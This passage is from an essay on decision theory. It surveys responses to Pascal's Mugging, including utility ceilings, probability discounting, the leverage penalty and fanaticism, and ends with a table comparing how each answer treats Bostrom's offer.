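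If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, events long ago in other galaxies affect how much our choices matter. Enough happiness there would bring the world near the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would then add only trivial value. In another case, the people of a utopia have good records showing that the past was as happy as the present, but they can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records and the past was terrible. One policy would help everyone alive if the records are true. Another would help a few people, and only if the records are false. Under a ceiling, the second policy may be better, because the world has much room for improvement only if its past was terrible. A ceiling can therefore make our choices depend on remote possibilities, which is what it was adopted to prevent.

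Utility also needs a lower bound to block threats, and it is hard to believe that additional years of suffering eventually stop making things worse. Kosonen adds that people who care about everyone's welfare will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some if they apply a bounded utility function to total welfare.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Pascal could keep his utilities unchanged and ignore the mugger's promise because it is so improbable. Bradley Monton defended this view in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal refuses Bostrom's offer and any larger offer he considers equally improbable. In this respect, discounting does better than a ceiling because the size of the promise no longer matters.

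A threshold for ignoring small probabilities looks arbitrary. Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to base one on an assumption behind expected utility theory, that an agent faces enough gambles for its luck to even out. As Kosonen explains, when someone repeats a gamble many times, the average gain is very likely to be close to the expected gain. But a man who met Bostrom's mugger every day for 80 years and paid every time would have about a 3 in a trillion chance of ever receiving a reward, so the long run gives him no reason to pay. Sotala admits that the exact threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, and the argument also seems to require a lower threshold for people who live longer or make more decisions.

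A worse problem is that the verdict depends on how finely we describe events. Suppose a factory has a 1% chance of a fire this year, which would cost 1,000 units, and sprinklers that cost 1 unit would prevent it. The expected loss is 10 units, so the owner should buy the sprinklers. But if she lists a fire in each of the year's roughly 31.5 million seconds as a separate possibility, each has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. These all fall below the one-in-a-million threshold, so she ignores them and leaves the factory unprotected, even though the overall risk of fire is the same. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) adds that an agent who has excluded a possibility no longer cares how probable it is, and so is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

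Pruss (2022) describes a game in which someone draws a whole number at random between −1 and some enormous N, and the player gets that many dollars. The game is plainly worth playing, but every number is so improbable that ignoring each improbable outcome leaves nothing to evaluate. We might instead ignore outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but the original rule doesn't specify whether to begin with the smallest prizes or the largest.

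Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and using the extremes at both ends only to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, an outcome counts as extreme when the agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing at least that well, or of doing at least that badly. Under this rule, called tail discounting, the factory owner buys the sprinklers, because the chance of losing 1,000 units is 1% however she divides the year. The rule also counts the middle prizes in Pruss's game. The mugger's 10¹⁸ days are an extreme outcome, so Pascal ignores them and keeps his wallet.

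Its authors don't endorse the rule. Under the rule, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than an almost imperceptibly larger chance of creating one. Just above the threshold, an agent with unbounded utility is as exposed to muggers as before. The sharp cutoff can also reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose Pascal uses the same threshold and can choose between a one-in-100,000 chance of 10⁹ happy days and one happy day for certain. The long shot is worth around 10,000 days, so he prefers it. But if he gets his choice only by winning a one-in-100 draw, the long shot's overall probability is one in 10 million, so he ignores it and prefers a 1% chance of a single day.

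A trader can profit from this. Before the draw, he charges Pascal a small fee to exchange the chance of the long shot for the chance of the certain day. If Pascal wins the draw, he pays a second fee to change back. Whether he wins or loses, Pascal ends up with what he would have had without trading, minus the fees. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Kosonen regards the version that exploits this kind of reversal as a difficult challenge for discounting. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues more generally that any precise procedure for choosing which outcomes to ignore either gives fanatical verdicts again or produces cyclic preferences.

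Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks that small probability is the wrong criterion for ignoring an outcome. Suppose a warlord asks for your pocket change and promises in return that, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now, he will release medicine that will save millions of children. Kaczmarek would pay, although snow there is extremely unlikely. He would not pay a stranger who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. Snow in Los Angeles fits our picture of how the world works, but we would have to discard that picture if the spell worked. He proposes that an agent may ignore outcomes that occur only in models of the world to which the agent gives very little credence. Pascal may therefore refuse Bostrom's mugger, but he is not required to.

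The proposal matches most people's reactions better than a threshold does. Kaczmarek concedes that a mugger can begin with an ordinary-sounding story, but argues that he must eventually turn to magic because there is a limit to what one person can realistically do. Balfour's mugger is a difficulty for this argument, because the plague, the vaccine plant and the 10¹⁶ future people in his story are all improbable in the way that snow in Los Angeles is, and none of them involves magic.

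### Letting credence fall with the promise

*Counting on numbers*, Peter Baumann's (2009) reply to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*, begins with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Nobody should agree to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1, which again means naming the higher number. Pascal goes first in this game when he gives the mugger odds of one in 10 quadrillion before hearing the promise. Baumann also observes that the mugger never answers Pascal's earlier remark that a larger reward is less likely to arrive. Baumann thinks Pascal's credence should keep falling as the promise grows.

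*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that Baumann's answer confuses the amount promised with the means of delivering it. A man with only a few livres at home is less likely to repay 20,000 than 100. But someone who can create happy days by magic can presumably create 10¹⁸ as easily as 10¹⁶, so the doubt is about whether he has the magic, and the number hardly affects it. A defender of Baumann can answer that a larger number is evidence of dishonesty, because a liar loses nothing by adding zeros. That justifies some reduction in credence, but credence would have to keep falling in proportion to the payoff, however large the payoff became. A complexity prior, under which 3^^^^3 is hardly less probable than 10¹⁰⁰, doesn't reduce credence nearly that fast.

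Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to name a single credence. He gives a formula instead. If the mugger promises x days of bliss, the probability that he delivers is

1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

Since this falls about as fast as x rises once x is large, no promise is worth even a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss. For any promise of x days, she says, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal had thought the chance of hearing a promise of x days was 1/2ˣ, and the colleagues cancel that factor exactly. Each possible promise now contributes

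x/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

to the value of paying. For large x, this is close to a millionth, and infinitely many such terms have an infinite sum. Pascal thinks the Boss's story has only a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of being true, but dividing every term by 10¹⁸ doesn't make the sum converge.

Pascal can restore convergence by replacing x with 2ˣ in the denominator. The mugger asks why he didn't start with that formula, and Pascal's only reason is that he wants to keep his wallet. This seems to me the right objection to Baumann's answer, because Pascal has chosen his credence to get the conclusion he wants when he should have based it on the evidence.

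### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson gave an independent reason for credence to fall in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. If a world contains N people whose lives depend on one person's decision, only one of them is making that decision. Someone who knows only that he is in that world should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to being the one deciding. Yudkowsky later called this reduction the leverage penalty.

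The penalty grows exactly as fast as the stakes. Suppose Pascal would otherwise give the mugger a credence of 10⁻¹⁶. A threat to kill N people is then worth

10⁻¹⁶ × 1/N × N = 10⁻¹⁶ lives

whether N is a thousand or 3^^^^3. Pascal keeps his money, and a bigger number doesn't help the mugger. Bostrom's offer fits the argument less well, because the only person who benefits is Pascal himself. A defender could count days instead of people. A life of 10¹⁸ further days contains one day on which Pascal makes this choice, so he should be surprised to find himself living through it. The offer is then worth 10⁻¹⁶ Utils too, but it takes a more contentious view of probability to treat one's own days as a crowd from which one has been drawn.

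In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that a listener can give the mugger's claim a prior so low that no experience could raise it to an even chance. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* retells his scene, in which a shabby stranger asks for five dollars and offers to do a googolplex's worth of good (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The listener replies that the probability of his affecting so many people is about one in a googolplex. If the stranger then tears open the sky, the listener should be impressed, but to reach an even chance he would need evidence that favoured the claim by a googolplex to one. If he allows that his senses might be producing random noise, b bits of experience can favour a claim by at most about 2ᵇ to one, so he would need more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. At a billion bits a second, 80 years of experience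 supplies about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bits.

A person who couldn't be convinced by any possible experience seems to have made a mistake about evidence, but the effect on his choices is milder than it first appears. The 1/N in his credence cancels the N in the payoff, so the expected value of the offer still depends on the evidence. If the sky is 10²⁰ times more likely to open given the stranger's story than without it, that value rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁴ lives, and the listener should pay, even though he remains practically certain that the stranger is lying. The penalty gives sensible advice in this case, but it stops his beliefs from responding to evidence as they should.

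### Other people in the alley

Hiller and Hasan prefer instead to reject the mugging's first premise, that the good result is more likely if Pascal pays. In their version, as Pascal reaches for his wallet, a passer-by points out that the alley may contain other muggers with other plans. One of them might give Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days precisely because he refused the first offer. The mugger's trick was to draw Pascal's attention to one remote possibility so that he overlooked the ones that favour refusing. Once he considers those too, he finds no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing.

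The two possibilities don't cancel merely because they are improbable. Hiller and Hasan think a driver should count the slight chance that her exhaust fumes make the world worse, since that chance is greater than the chance that they improve it. When the mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of a quadrillion moments, each with a tiny probability, Pascal steps back because doing so makes each attack less likely. This avoids the factory owner's mistake without changing expected utility theory.

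They also deny that the mugger's word counts in his favour. A being with limitless powers would hardly need ten livres, so asking for them is evidence that he has no such powers. Suppose that before the man speaks, Pascal's credence that he is an Operator is 10⁻¹⁵, and that one Operator in a million would beg for a wallet, while one ordinary stranger in a thousand would try this story. Hearing the story lowers the credence to about 10⁻¹⁸. If one Operator in ten keeps his word, the offer of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of about a tenth of a Util, so Pascal refuses.

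The mugger can promise more, and the larger the promise, the closer to equal the rival credences must be, as with the second Operator who rewards people for keeping their wallets. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to assign a greater total to either side. But lacking a reason to think two quantities unequal doesn't give him a reason to think them equal. They suggest matching each remote possibility on one side with one on the other, but when there are infinitely many of increasing size, we can match them in more than one way. We could pair every reward for paying with an equally probable reward for refusing that is just as large, or with one twice as large.

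### Pascal's doubts about his own arithmetic

Perhaps Pascal shouldn't trust a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that he made up in an alley. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, gives him a friend, Arnauld, who suggests planning for the mistakes he is likely to make. Some muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and some only 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal is equally likely to meet either kind. He can't tell them apart, so his estimate is a coin toss between the two figures. The credence he ought to use, whatever his estimate, is the average:

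½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

Suppose a mugger always offers what looks to Pascal like a 50% profit. If Pascal estimates a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger will deliver, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. These are really worth about 0.75 Utils, less than the wallet, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he estimates a 10⁻²⁰ chance, the mugger must promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are really worth more than 7,500 Utils. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers he finds less credible and refuse those he finds more credible.

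Bostrom's offer is still worth accepting after the correction. Its estimated value, 100 Utils at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, falls to about 50, which is still far more than the wallet is worth. Arnauld then suggests a second model, in which errors are symmetrical in orders of magnitude. Such errors raise estimates on average, because the mean of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is nearly four times the middle figure. Pascal would then have more reason to distrust a high estimate, and might resist some very generous offers. But Arnauld admits that any correction is finite, so a large enough promise still succeeds.

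He thinks the exercise is more useful for donors. Someone choosing between bed nets and a speculative machine that might help far more people relies on her own estimate of a small probability. If she has reason to think she overestimates such probabilities, scaling them down may well change her decision, since nobody will raise the reward in response. The mugger can offset the same correction by promising more.

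### Background uncertainty

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* replaces the rule of maximising expected utility with the weaker requirement that rational agents not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one. On its own, this requirement allows Pascal either to pay or to keep his wallet, because neither option dominates the other. Keeping the wallet gives him the better chance of getting at least 1 Util, and paying gives him the better chance of getting at least 2.

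In Tarsney's account, a person's choice only partly determines how good the world is, and the rest, the background, is uncertain. Adding the same uncertain background to both options can make one dominate the other. Suppose the background follows a two-sided exponential distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls by the same proportion over each equal distance. Let s be its average distance from the centre. If Pascal keeps his wallet, the extra Util lifts the total past a given level only if the background falls short of that level by less than 1 Util, which near the centre has a probability of about 1/(2s). If he pays, he has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a gain that would lift the total past that level from almost anywhere below it. The background is below a central level about half the time, so paying adds about ½ × 10⁻¹⁶ to the probability of passing it. Once s exceeds about 10¹⁶ Utils, paying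 raises that probability more than keeping the wallet does. The same holds at the other levels, so paying dominates.

So if Pascal cares only about his own life and has perhaps 5,000 or 25,000 days left, his uncertainty is far below that spread and he may keep his wallet. Promising more days wouldn't change this, because the comparison near the centre depends on the probability. But for an ordinary risk, such as a 10% chance of a large enough gain, a spread of little more than 10 Utils makes the gamble compulsory. Tarsney thus recovers much of the everyday advice of expected utility theory and leaves the most extreme long shots optional.

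A person who cares about all the welfare in the universe may be uncertain about its total by more than 10¹⁶ Utils, and the same reasoning can then require her to pay. It also makes her decision about the wallet depend on how uncertain she is about distant galaxies, which is similar to the dependence that Beckstead and Thomas found so strange in timid theories. Nobody who takes this view can call the victim irrational for paying.

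### Paying the mugger

Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He grants that it sounds absurd to prefer a minuscule chance of an enormous good to a certain benefit, but thinks that every way of rejecting this preference is worse. One of his arguments resembles the series of tickets. Another, the Indology argument, concerns someone who doesn't know how much happiness and misery there was in ancient India. If she rejects fanaticism, she can end up declining a long shot that she knows she would prefer whatever she learned about ancient India. It seems wrong to refuse a gamble merely because one hasn't done research that would lead one to accept it whatever the results.

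Beckstead and Thomas suggest another reason for this view. People are bad at imagining very large payoffs, and they can't help suspecting a trick when they picture a real mugger. Their reluctance to pay may come from these two tendencies, in which case it doesn't show what they should do if the probabilities really were as stated.

The principle behind the Indology argument also causes trouble for fanatics. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines it together with the argument about distant galaxies. Kosonen points out that, given stochastic dominance, a general principle of deferring to what one would conclude after learning more implies that fanaticism is false. The same principle implies that fanaticism is true if we add that unaffected background facts shouldn't alter the ranking of options. Lin's case shows why fanatics can't accept the deference principle without restriction.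 Whatever she learned about one St Petersburg ticket, she would prefer the other, yet she has no reason to prefer it now.

Beckstead and Thomas derive a similar conflict from recklessness alone, without assuming expected utility. They also show that a reckless agent must become obsessed with infinity. If the agent would give up any finite good for a small chance of a sufficiently large finite one, it should be at least as willing to give it up for the same chance of an infinite one. The mugger's assurance that his powers are finite would then make his offer no more attractive to such an agent.

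Kosonen illustrates a problem with fanaticism through a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets into existence, and tails brings 50 years of agony for everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that even if humanity accepts the offer every 50 years for a billion years, it has a one-in-a-googolplex chance of ever seeing heads. Pascal accepts each time because the expected value is immense. A fanatic has to say that Pascal is right to accept, and that the inhabitants of every planet Satan visits are too, even though almost certainly nobody will ever be happy again.

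### Values for infinite sums

An agent who keeps unbounded utility and accepts the mugger's offer still faces gambles whose expected utilities diverge. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives divergent sums exact infinite values from the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small quantities that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If ω is the infinite number that corresponds to the running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, a St Petersburg gamble is worth ω. The same gamble with an extra happy day is worth ω + 1, and an even chance of the original gamble is worth ω/2.

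This approach ranks a St Petersburg gamble with a bonus above the same gamble without it, which restricting the domain does not do. But dominance still fails, because Christiano's proof applies no matter what kind of numbers are used to measure utility.

Bostrom's offer already has a finite expected utility, so it is still worth 99 Utils and Pascal still pays. The walker deciding whether to take an umbrella may be worse off than before. Her options tied when both had a value of plain ∞. Suppose now that taking the umbrella gives her a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a St Petersburg gamble, valued at ω, and leaving it gives her a 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance. Leaving it is better by 10⁻¹⁶ × ω, minus the 1 unit of value she loses by getting wet more often. Since 10⁻¹⁶ × ω is infinite, the tiny difference in her chance of the gamble outweighs the rain.

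### The answers side by side

The table uses Bostrom's figures, a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a promise of 10¹⁸ days. The second column shows which of the mugging's four premises, if any, each answer rejects.

| Answer | Premise it gives up | Bostrom's offer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on utility | Value keeps growing | Refuse if the ceiling is below about 10¹⁶ Utils | Remote, unaffected events can alter what is best |
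| Ignore small probabilities | Choice by expected utility | Refuse | Verdicts depend on how we divide events, or reverse near the threshold |
| Ignore outlandish possibilities | Choice by expected utility | May refuse | No protection from a mugger with an ordinary story |
| Credence falls with the promise | The payoff outweighs the credence | Refuse if it falls fast enough | No independent reason for the rate |
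| Leverage penalty | The payoff outweighs the credence | Refuse | No experience could establish some claims |
| Many muggers | The reward is likelier if he pays | Refuse | Rival possibilities must balance almost exactly |
| Allow for one's own errors | None | Usually pay | Favours the least credible muggers |
| Stochastic dominance | Choice by expected utility | Either, unless background uncertainty is vast | Can't condemn paying |
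| Accept fanaticism | None | Pay | Near-certain ruin for a remote chance of a vast good |
| Hyperreal values for infinite sums | None | Pay | Tiny chances of infinite value outweigh everything finite |
| No value for some gambles | None | Pay | Can't rank the excluded gambles |
| No value for some outcomes | Value keeps growing | Depends on the rule for gaps | Needs a limit, and a smaller promise can still succeed |
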